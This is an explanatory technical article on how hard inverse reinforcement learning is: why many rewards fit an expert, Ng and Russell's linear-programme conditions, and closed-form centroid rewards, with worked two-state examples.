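# How hard is inverse reinforcement learning, and which forms of reward function can be recovered efficiently or by formula?

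## What is the inverse problem, and what would count as solving it efficiently?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with observed behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it.

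Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, described the problem roughly as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces two common motives for solving this problem to Russell. First, people and animals have preferences that nobody can write down by hand, so a scientist who wants a computational model of them has to infer the reward. Second, a reward function tends to remain valid after changes in the environment that make a learned routine useless. The best-known application in the survey is helicopter flight, where researchers used recorded data to infer an expert pilot's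 preferences over 24 features of the flight, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

Arora and Doshi also count the amount of computation required among the main challenges of the field, since it tends to grow disproportionately with the size of the problem. Finding some reward that fits the behaviour is usually easy, and often trivial, but the problem becomes hard when the reward must take a particular form, when one must choose among the many rewards that fit, or when the environment is too large to write out.

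### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. An MDP consists of:

- a finite set of states, $n$ of them;
- a finite set of actions, $m$ of them;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
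- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step of delay;
- a reward function $r(s,a)$, one number for each pair of state and action.

Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging such a reward over the next state gives an equivalent $r(s,a)$, so the simpler notation loses no generality as long as the transition probabilities stay fixed.

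A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and its action values $Q^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation

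$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An optimal policy takes only actions that maximise $Q^*$ in the current state.

The two-state example has states A and B and actions *stay* and *switch*. *Stay* always keeps the agent where it is, *switch* always moves it to the other state, and the discount factor is 1/2. Suppose for now that the reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. An agent that stays in B forever collects a discounted total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the optimal value of B is 2. From A, the best plan is to switch to B and stay there. The switch earns nothing and the value of B is discounted by half, so the optimal value of A is 1. The optimal action values are then 1/2 for staying in A, 1 for switching out of A, 2 for staying in B and 1/2 for switching out of B.

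The forward problem is to find a best policy for a given reward. Linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits in each table entry, as *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* explains (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling 2013, originally from 1995). This is a natural standard of efficiency for the inverse problem, in which the observer knows everything about the MDP except the reward $r$. The observer instead has the policy of an agent, called the expert in the literature, or only recorded runs of the expert's states and actions (trajectories).

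### Three links between reward and behaviour

To infer a reward, the observer must first assume a behaviour model, which specifies how the policy depends on the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume one of three behaviour models.

The oldest is that the expert is *optimal*: in every state the expert reaches, each action it takes maximises $Q^*$.

A *soft-optimal* expert maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. With a temperature $\lambda > 0$, the quantity to maximise is

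$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The logarithmic term averages out to the entropy of the policy, a standard measure of randomness. Exactly one policy achieves the maximum, namely

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a')/\lambda\big)},$$

where $Q_\lambda$ solves a softened Bellman equation:

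$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; \lambda \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s',a')/\lambda\big).$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. Papers often label this model maximum causal entropy.

Under the remaining model, *softmax over optimal action values*, the expert chooses with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

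for some temperature $\beta > 0$. Other names for it are Boltzmann rationality and, after the methods that made it popular, the Bayesian IRL model.

The two random models are easy to mix up. The ordinary $Q^*$ is the value when the agent acts optimally from the next step on, whereas $Q_\lambda$ includes the randomness of the agent's later choices. In the two-state example, with the reward above, an optimal expert always switches out of A and always stays in B. Softmax over $Q^*$ at temperature 1 gives a 62% chance of switching out of A and an 82% chance of staying in B. For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, the chances are 59% and 79%. An observer who assumed the wrong model would therefore infer a slightly different reward from the same percentages.

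### Why more than one reward always fits

The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the observed policy fits the behaviour model. When the reward may be any table of numbers, this set never has just one member.

Under the optimal model, the reward that is zero everywhere fits every expert, because every policy is optimal for it. Excluding the zero reward does not help much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) excludes it by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but a reward that gives every state and action the same positive amount still fits every expert. Different nontrivial rewards can also fit the same expert. For example, if the expert never takes some action, lowering the reward for that action leaves the expert's policy optimal.

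The soft-optimal and softmax models do better against zero. A zero reward makes the agent choose uniformly at random, so it fits only an expert who does that. But another ambiguity affects all three models. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Along any run, the extra terms cancel in pairs because the discounted potential that the agent gains on entering a state is what it loses one step later. Only the starting state's term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, remains. Every policy's value from a state $s$ therefore drops by the same amount $\Phi(s)$, and so does every action value there, so comparisons between actions do not change. In the two exponential formulas, the numerator and denominator share a common factor, which cancels. Skalse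 and Abate credit Andrew Ng and colleagues with the 1999 proof that shaping preserves optimal policies for any transition probabilities.

A shaped reward can look very different from the original. In the two-state example, let the potential be 0 at A and 2 at B. Staying in B then earns 0 instead of 1, and leaving B earns −2. Switching out of A earns 1, and staying in A still earns 0. The gap between the two action values remains 1/2 in A and 3/2 in B, so an expert of any of the three kinds behaves the same under both rewards.

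Since $\Phi$ has one free number per state, the feasible set contains at least an $n$-dimensional family of rewards and is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the feasible sets of all three models are unbounded, so one cannot put a uniform probability distribution on them without first restricting them.

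Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment it was learned from, and that no such guarantee holds for a new environment. The two rewards just described show how a transfer can fail. If the two actions swapped effects in state A, *stay* would lead to B and *switch* would leave the agent in A. Under the original reward, the best plan would then be to choose *stay*, reach B and remain there. Under the shaped reward, it would be to keep choosing *switch*, earning 1 each time and never leaving A.

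### Four tasks that go by one name

Researchers use "solving" an IRL problem for several different jobs, and a result about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The easiest task is to *output any reward that fits*. For an optimal expert and an unrestricted table this is trivial, because a program can print $nm$ zeros without looking at the expert. A fast algorithm for this task is therefore worth little unless it guarantees something more. Lazzati and Metelli use the term "best-case" for methods that take an arbitrary member of the feasible set and plan with it in a new environment, since these methods work if the chosen reward happens to be the true one. They cite several empirical studies in which such methods often failed to generalise.

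A more informative task is to describe every reward that fits. There are infinitely many, so the answer has to be a finite description of the set. Ng and Russell gave one for optimal experts in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the tabular case, it is a list of linear constraints, which can be used to test quickly whether a proposed reward fits.

Another task is to *select one reward, or one course of action, by a stated criterion*. Even with the same expert and constraints, the choice of criterion can decide whether the computation is easy. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones, which gave them a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Lazzati and Metelli consider an observer who must act in a new environment, and they measure a policy's loss as the gap between its value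 and the best attainable value. One cautious rule is to minimise the largest loss that any fitting reward (within fixed bounds) could produce. They note that this is computationally hard in general because the inner step maximises a convex function, which can peak at any of a great many corners of the feasible set, and a local search may stop at the wrong one. If the observer instead minimises the average loss over a suitable bounded part of the same set, it is enough to plan with the average reward of that part, its centroid, for which they derive an explicit formula.

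Finally, an observer may want only *a policy that does as well as the expert*. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the classic algorithm for this. After a small number of iterations, it returns a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never find that reward. An observer who knows the expert's whole policy can just copy it if the environment is unchanged, so the problem becomes interesting when the observer has only sample runs. Such a policy is enough for imitation, where, as Skalse and Abate observe, it is not fundamentally important that the inferred preferences be the true ones, but it is not enough for someone who wants to understand what an agent is trying to achieve.

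### The environment and the form of the reward

The same problem can be easy or infeasible depending on how the environment is described to the algorithm. Littman and colleagues assume a full table of transition probabilities, $n \times n \times m$ numbers, but many environments have a far shorter description. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) uses succinct representations, in which a state is an assignment of true or false to a list of variables and a compact rule generates the transitions. The number of states is typically exponential in the length of such a description. Thirty variables give more than a billion states, and the transition table for a single action would have about $10^{18}$ entries. An algorithm that is efficient relative to the size of the table is then impractical. In other cases the observer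 has neither table nor rule and can only draw samples from the environment.

The form of the reward also matters. A free table has $nm$ unknown numbers. A linear reward, $r(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$, has only $k$ unknown weights because the features $\phi_i$, such as the helicopter's 24, are known in advance. Researchers also use quadratic functions, neural networks and rewards that are mostly zero or follow a short rule. Restricting the form reduces the ambiguity but doesn't always remove it. If the reward may depend only on the state, most potentials are ruled out because the term they add varies with the action, but adding the same constant everywhere still doesn't change the behavior. Restrictions can also rule out the easy answers, and under the soft-optimal and softmax models they can leave no reward that fits.

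### What "efficient" means

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This is the usual formal meaning of "efficient", but it includes algorithms that are too slow to be practical. Littman and colleagues remark that the polynomial-time linear programming methods of their day were too slow on MDPs to be used much.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) gives a recent example from forward reinforcement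 learning, where finding a policy within 0.05 of the target is NP-hard for one class of large decision problems. Such results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. Most researchers believe that it does, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). NP-hardness results also concern the worst case, so typical instances may still be manageable.

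A few hardness results need no such condition. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that when small logical circuits describe the MDP, even approximating the best policy to within a fixed additive error is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either.

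*Sample complexity* is the number of observations an algorithm needs for a stated accuracy and confidence, regardless of computing time. A problem that needs few samples can still be hard to compute. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies forward problems in which the optimal values are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. A number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough to determine a good policy, but no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds one unless NP equals RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as an MDP. Each state stands for a true-or-false assignment to the puzzle's variables, each action flips a variable in some clause that the assignment violates, and the large reward is at the one assignment that satisfies every clause, so an agent that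 acts well has solved the puzzle. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of sample bounds, advises readers to treat such bounds as targets set by the available information and to assess computing time separately. Likewise, a theorem that IRL needs few demonstrations does not show that the reward can be computed quickly.

A *closed form* is an explicit expression that a computer evaluates with a fixed list of standard operations, such as taking logarithms and solving one linear system, and without any search. The value function of a known policy has one:

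$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, $r_\pi$ lists its expected reward in each state and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ordinary elimination evaluates this in about $n^3$ steps. The optimal value function has no comparable general formula, because of the maximum in the Bellman equation, and an algorithm has to search for it or solve a linear programme.

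IRL papers give closed-form solutions for different objects. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits earlier work with a closed-form description of the whole feasible set for a soft-optimal expert, and adds that a single environment still identifies the reward only partially. Lazzati and Metelli's formula gives the centroid of a bounded piece of the feasible set. Neither formula identifies the expert's actual reward. A formula with one entry per state is also quick to evaluate for a thousand states, but not for the billion states that thirty variables can generate.

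## Can a fitting reward be found quickly when every state can be listed?

The observer's task is easiest in a tabular MDP, one small enough for a computer to list every state and action, when the expert behaves optimally and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. In applied work, observers more often have a limited number of recorded runs, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, especially when the expert is a person. The tabular case is still the place to start, because it separates the difficulty of finding a fitting reward from the difficulty of choosing among all the rewards that fit.

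### The condition on a state-only reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, begins by describing all the rewards that fit. Suppose the reward is state-only, meaning that $R(s)$ depends only on the state $s$, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state. The expert's value function is $V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R$.

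The expert is optimal exactly when no one-step deviation pays, meaning that the agent never gains by taking a different action once and following the expert afterwards. An optimal expert obviously passes this test. Conversely, if no such deviation pays in any state, $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation, and the only function that satisfies it is the optimal value function. So the whole requirement is that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

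$$R(s) + \gamma\,(P_E V)(s) \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma\,(P_a V)(s).$$

The reward $R(s)$ stands on both sides because it doesn't depend on the action. It cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows in the opening steps of the proof. What remains (for $\gamma > 0$) is $P_E V \ge P_a V$: the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

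$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inverse exists for every discount factor below 1. Everything to the left of $R$ is known, so this is a list of $n(m-1)$ linear inequalities in $n$ unknowns, one for each state and each action that the expert does not take there. If all of them hold strictly, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. To test a proposed reward, a computer solves one linear system for $V$ and then compares the actions in each state.

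In the two-state example, the expert switches out of A and stays in B. Its values are $V(B) = 2R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + R(B)$. In A, the expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads back to A, so the condition is $V(B) \ge V(A)$. In B, the expert's action again leads to B and the alternative to A, which gives the same inequality. Both reduce to

$$R(B) \ge R(A).$$

Half of all state-only rewards pass, including the zero reward and every constant, which satisfy the inequality with equality.

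Suppose instead that the expert switches in both states. Leaving A for B requires $V(B) \ge V(A)$, and leaving B for A requires $V(A) \ge V(B)$, so the two values must be equal. The two rewards must then be equal as well. Only constant rewards fit this expert, and under a constant reward every other policy is optimal too. To explain why an agent would keep moving back and forth, the reward must therefore depend on more than the state, for example by rewarding the switch itself.

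### Every reward that fits, written out

If the reward may depend on the action as well, the observer can write down the whole feasible set. A reward fits the expert exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \xi(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state and $\xi$ is a penalty that is zero on the expert's action and zero or negative on every other action.

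For the proof, first suppose the expert is optimal for $r$. Let $V$ be the optimal value function and let $\xi(s,a)$ be $Q^*(s,a) - V(s)$, the change in value from taking $a$ once. This change is zero for the expert's action and never positive. Conversely, suppose $r is built from any $V$ and any permitted penalty $\xi$. The value of taking $a$ and then collecting $V$ from the next state on is $V(s) + \xi(s,a)$. Its maximum over actions is $V(s)$, which the expert's action attains, so $V$ solves the Bellman equation and the expert is optimal.

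In the two-state example, the reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, and the values are 1 in A and 2 in B. The penalties are −1/2 for staying in A and −3/2 for switching out of B, the same gaps between action values as in the earlier calculation.

The description also shows how little an optimal expert's policy reveals about the reward. The observer can freely choose $n$ values $V$ and $n(m-1)$ penalties, each zero or negative, which makes $nm$ numbers, as many as the reward has entries. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore imposes only inequalities on the reward's entries, with no equations between them. Changing $V$ is the same as potential shaping, and changing the penalties is the other ambiguity described earlier, which is that the observer doesn't know how much worse the actions the expert never takes are.

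The description stays linear in two variations. If the expert mixes several actions in one state, they must all tie for best, so their penalties are zero. If the expert never reaches some states, its behaviour there is unknown, and every action in those states may have a negative penalty. $V$ is then only an upper bound on the optimal value at those states, but it remains exact at the states the expert reaches.

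The reward depends only on the state when the right-hand side is the same for every action. Then $\xi(s,a) = \gamma\,(P_aV - P_EV)(s)$, and requiring $\xi \le 0$ gives Ng and Russell's condition. This form lets a program treat $V$ as the unknown, impose $P_E V \ge P_a V$, and then compute $R = V - \gamma P_E V$ without inverting a matrix.

### A reward that costs nothing to find

One member of the feasible set requires no calculation. Give the agent 1 whenever it takes the action the expert would take, and 0 otherwise:

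$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the expert's action in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The expert earns 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can earn more, so the expert is optimal. In the notation above, $V$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere and the penalty for each other action is −1.

A computer can write this reward down by copying the policy into a table of $nm$ entries, without using the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Unlike the zero reward, it makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, because any departure from that policy loses some reward. Trying to rule out trivial answers by requiring a non-zero reward, or one that makes only the expert's policy optimal, therefore does not make the problem harder.

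This reward only restates the policy, since it gives the expert the aim of doing what the expert does. In the two-state example, the reward is the same for switching out of A and for staying in B, so it doesn't indicate that the expert might be going to B because it wants to be there.

A state-only reward cannot reproduce the policy in this way, and the always-switching expert shows that sometimes no informative state-only reward exists. Deciding whether one exists is still easy, because it requires only a linear programme, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The programme finds the largest margin $t$ by which every inequality in Ng and Russell's condition can hold when all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Some state-only reward makes the expert's policy the unique optimum exactly when this $t$ is positive.

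### Choosing by margin

Ng and Russell called the surplus of fitting rewards degeneracy and proposed what they described as natural heuristics for removing it. For a state-only reward, their rule of separating the expert's policy from worse ones becomes a programme that maximises

$$\sum_{s} \; \min_{a \ne \pi_E(s)} \Big[(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R\Big](s) \;-\; c \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the fitting condition and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. The bracket measures how much more valuable the next state is, on average, after the expert's action than after $a$. The minimum picks the closest rival in each state, and the sum adds up these margins. The last term, with a weight $c$ that the observer chooses, penalises large rewards on the view that small ones are simpler. The bound $R_{\max}$ is necessary because doubling a reward doubles its margins, so without a bound the programme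 could have no maximum.

Minima and absolute values are not linear, but a standard technique replaces them with linear constraints. For each state $s$, it adds one variable that cannot exceed any of the margins at $s$ and another that is at least as large as both $R(s)$ and $-R(s)$. The objective maximises the first and penalises the second, so at the optimum they equal the smallest margin and $|R(s)|$. The result is a single linear programme with $3n$ variables and roughly $n(m+3)$ constraints.

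A slightly larger example shows how the size penalty works. Let there be three states, A, B and C, and let the agent be able to move from any state to any state, or remain where it is. The expert always goes to C and stays there. The fitting condition reduces to $R(C) \ge R(A)$ and $R(C) \ge R(B)$, and leaves the order of A and B open. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the programme maximises

$$3\big[R(C) - \max(R(A), R(B))\big] - c\big(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|\big).$$

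For $c$ below 1.5, the best reward is 1 in C and −1 in the other two states. For $c$ between 1.5 and 3, it is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, so C looks like a goal. Above 3, the penalty outweighs the margins and the programme returns a reward of 0 in every state.

The answer therefore depends on the weight, which the expert's behaviour does not determine. In all three cases the programme treats A and B alike. The expert may strongly prefer A to B, which would matter to anyone using the reward in an environment where C is out of reach. The rule takes little computation and avoids the zero reward if the observer chooses $c$ well, but it is not guaranteed to find the expert's actual reward. The size penalty also tends to favour rewards with many zeros, but finding the reward with the fewest non-zero entries is a different and harder problem.

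### What the new algorithm for linear programming changes

Linear programming has had polynomial-time algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that these algorithms are weakly polynomial, meaning that the bound on their running time depends on the number of bits in the data as well as the number of variables and constraints. When the numbers have more bits, each arithmetic operation takes longer, and the ellipsoid method also performs more operations.

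A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids that second effect. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines such an algorithm by two conditions. The number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons must be at most polynomial in the *count* of numbers in the input, whatever their length. The length of the numbers that arise during the computation must be at most polynomial in the length of the input. The mathematician Stephen Smale included finding such an algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the coming century.

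OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026, and Kalai (2026) covers it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic and OpenAI has formalised the key claims about it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

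Ng and Russell's programme could already be solved in polynomial time. Now the number of operations has a bound that depends only on $n$ and $m$, and not on how many digits the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the reward bound or the penalty weight have. Setting up the programme requires computing $(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}$, which can be done by Gaussian elimination. Dadush and colleagues note that elimination needs care to keep the sizes of the numbers under control, but careful versions exist. The whole route from the expert's policy to the selected reward is therefore strongly polynomial, and so is testing whether an informative state-only reward exists.

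The forward problem had a strongly polynomial algorithm before the inverse one did. Dadush and colleagues list discounted MDPs among the classes of linear programmes that already had such algorithms, thanks to Yinyu Ye's work in 2005. Ye's bound is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is a fixed constant. Ng and Russell's programme is not an MDP, so Ye's result did not cover it. The general algorithm covers both problems at any discount factor below 1.

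None of this means that existing software will run faster, and it does not help with environments too large to list.

On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns the simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programmes by walking from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. The disproof shows that the shortest walk between two corners can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem, so no simplex method that visits only exact corners can be guaranteed to finish in a polynomial number of steps. Huiberts thinks the result has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real software departs from the textbook method, for example by slightly perturbing the constraints.

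### The worst case and the average

The margin rule accounts only for the environment where the expert acted. Someone who wants to use the reward elsewhere may prefer one of the rules from the previous section, which minimise the observer's largest or average loss in the new environment.

To compute the largest loss, the observer considers only fitting rewards with entries between −1 and 1, because Lazzati and Metelli show that without such bounds the largest loss is infinite for every policy. For any one policy of the observer's and one rival policy, the rival's advantage is a linear function of the reward, so a single linear programme finds the fitting reward that makes it largest. The computational difficulty is that the observer has to consider every rival, and there are $m^n$ policies that choose one action per state. With two actions and thirty states, this means solving more than a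 billion linear programmes. A strongly polynomial algorithm improves the guarantee for each programme but does not reduce their number.

This count does not prove that the problem is hard, because checking every rival is only the most obvious method. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the inner step maximises a convex function. That is good reason to expect no fast algorithm, though it does not prove that this particular problem is NP-hard.

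Averaging the loss is much easier, because planning with the average reward is enough. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. The best attainable value under each reward does not depend on which policy the observer picks, so it does not affect the choice.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir took this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which assumes an expert who follows a softmax over optimal action values. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents the observer's beliefs before seeing the expert, and update it using the expert's choices. They estimate the mean of the resulting posterior distribution by averaging the rewards along a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the reward, computes the optimal action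 values for the new reward, and compares how probable the expert's recorded choices are before and after the change. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk spend more time at more probable rewards.

Every proposal therefore requires solving a forward problem, or at least repairing an earlier solution, and the walk needs many proposals for an accurate average. Computing the average exactly may be no easier. For an optimal expert and a prior that is uniform between bounds, the posterior mean is the centroid of a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Luis Rademacher proved in 2007 that computing the exact centroid of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. An explicit formula for the average reward requires a special choice of the region to average over.

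### Why a cube of rewards favours some policies

Ramachandran and Amir's uninformative prior gives equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can still favour some policies over others, because a reward drawn from it may be more likely to make one policy optimal than another.

Suppose the four rewards in the two-state example are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Integrating over the cube of possible rewards gives the probability that each of the four policies with one action per state is optimal. The probability is 5/36, about 14%, for staying in both states and 31/108, about 29%, for each of the other three policies. Staying in both states is optimal less often because, if one state has a much higher reward for staying, the agent does better by moving there from the other state.

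The explicit description of the feasible set helps to explain the imbalance. For a fixed policy $\pi$, it gives a linear map from $n$ values and $n(m-1)$ penalties to a reward. This map multiplies volumes by the determinant of $I - \gamma P_\pi$, which depends on the policy. In the example, the determinant is 1/4 for the policy that stays in both states, 3/4 for the one that switches in both, and 1/2 for the other two.

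Lazzati and Metelli therefore replace the cube. For an optimal expert, they let each value range between $-C_1k_\pi$ and $C_1k_\pi$, where

$$k_\pi = |\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/n},$$

and each penalty between $-C_2$ and 0, for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The factor $k_\pi$ appears once for each of the $n$ values, so it cancels the determinant exactly. Every deterministic policy then occupies the same volume, $(2C_1)^n C_2^{\,n(m-1)}$. Suitable constants make the new region large enough to contain the whole cube. For soft-optimal and softmax experts, similar bounds give equal weight to all policies in which every action has at least some minimum probability.

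Lazzati and Metelli use the region as a mathematical device for weighting the fitting rewards, and do not present it as a statement of belief about an expert's aims. It would be odd for such a belief to depend on the environment and the behaviour model, as the region does. They also note that the equal treatment of policies may not carry over to a different environment.

### The centroid formulas

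For an optimal expert who reaches every state, the fitting rewards in this region are all those that come from values between symmetric bounds and penalties between $-C_2$ and 0. The values average to zero, so the terms that contain $V$ vanish. The penalties average to $-C_2/2$ on every action the expert avoids and are zero on the expert's own. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which policies are best, so the region's average, or centroid, is equivalent to the imitation reward, which gives 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other and took no computation to find.

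The terms in $V$ vanish in the same way for the other two behaviour models, and the expert's probabilities determine the rest. The table gives the three formulas, up to rescaling, and their values for an expert of each kind in the two-state example at temperature 1.

| Expert | Centroid reward for action $a$ in state $s$ | Switch, stay in A | Stay, switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if $a$ is the expert's action, otherwise 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
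| Soft-optimal | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ | −0.53, −0.88 | −0.23, −1.58 |
| Softmax over optimal action values | $\log \dfrac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_E(a' \mid s)}$ | 0, −0.50 | 0, −1.50 |

The two logarithmic formulas work only if the expert reaches every state and gives every action a positive probability, and if $C_2$ is large enough to allow the resulting penalties. If an optimal expert never reaches some states, every action in those states gets a reward of $1/m$, which is the average of the imitation rewards over all the ways the expert might have behaved there.

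The weighting of policies matters only in that last case. When the expert reaches every state, its policy is fully known, so the weights of other policies don't affect the answer. Any region with symmetric bounds on the values and the same bounds on all the penalties would have given the same formula for the optimal expert. The average is easy to compute because the region bounds values and penalties separately, whereas the cube bounds the entries of the reward, which mix the two.

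The centroid takes as little computing time as any rule could, since it has one entry per state and action and each needs at most a logarithm. It does not depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer can estimate it from recorded runs alone, though how many runs are needed is a separate question. Lazzati and Metelli remark that, under the new prior, the sampling methods are necessarily slower and less accurate than the formula because they add an approximation.

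### What the average leaves out

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the behaviour model is right, a policy that is optimal for the centroid in the expert's own environment is also optimal there for the expert's true reward. For the two random models, this policy improves on the expert, who sometimes takes inferior actions. But an observer who stays in that environment could instead take the expert's most frequent action in each state.

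The rule is meant to carry behaviour over to a new environment, and losing $V$ is a drawback there because the value function records which states are worth reaching. Once $V$ has averaged out, the centroid only compares actions within each state. For an expert who follows a softmax over $Q^*$, the centroid is the expert's true reward after potential shaping, with the expert's own optimal value function as the potential. The observer can then tell exactly how much worse each inferior action is, but not why.

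In the previous section's altered environment, the two actions swap effects in A, so an expert who cares only about staying in B would choose *stay* in A. All three centroids in the table recommend *switch* there every time. An agent that follows them repeats the expert's original action, never reaches B, and earns no reward. However, the shaped reward from that section fits the expert's behaviour equally well, and under it *switch* is the right choice. The behaviour gives no reason to prefer either reward, so a different selection rule could avoid this failure only by risking the opposite one, unless it used a further assumption about the reward.

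Lazzati and Metelli saw the same tendency in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid. In one, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The new environment reversed the four arrow actions, so the command for *left* moved the agent right. Planning with the centroid gave a policy quite similar to one built to match, as closely as possible, how often the expert had taken each action in each state. Intuitively, they write, both policies are attempts to replay the demonstrated actions. These simulations were illustrations on small grids with known policies, and they measured how closely the new policy resembled the expert's behaviour, not how well it achieved the expert's aims.

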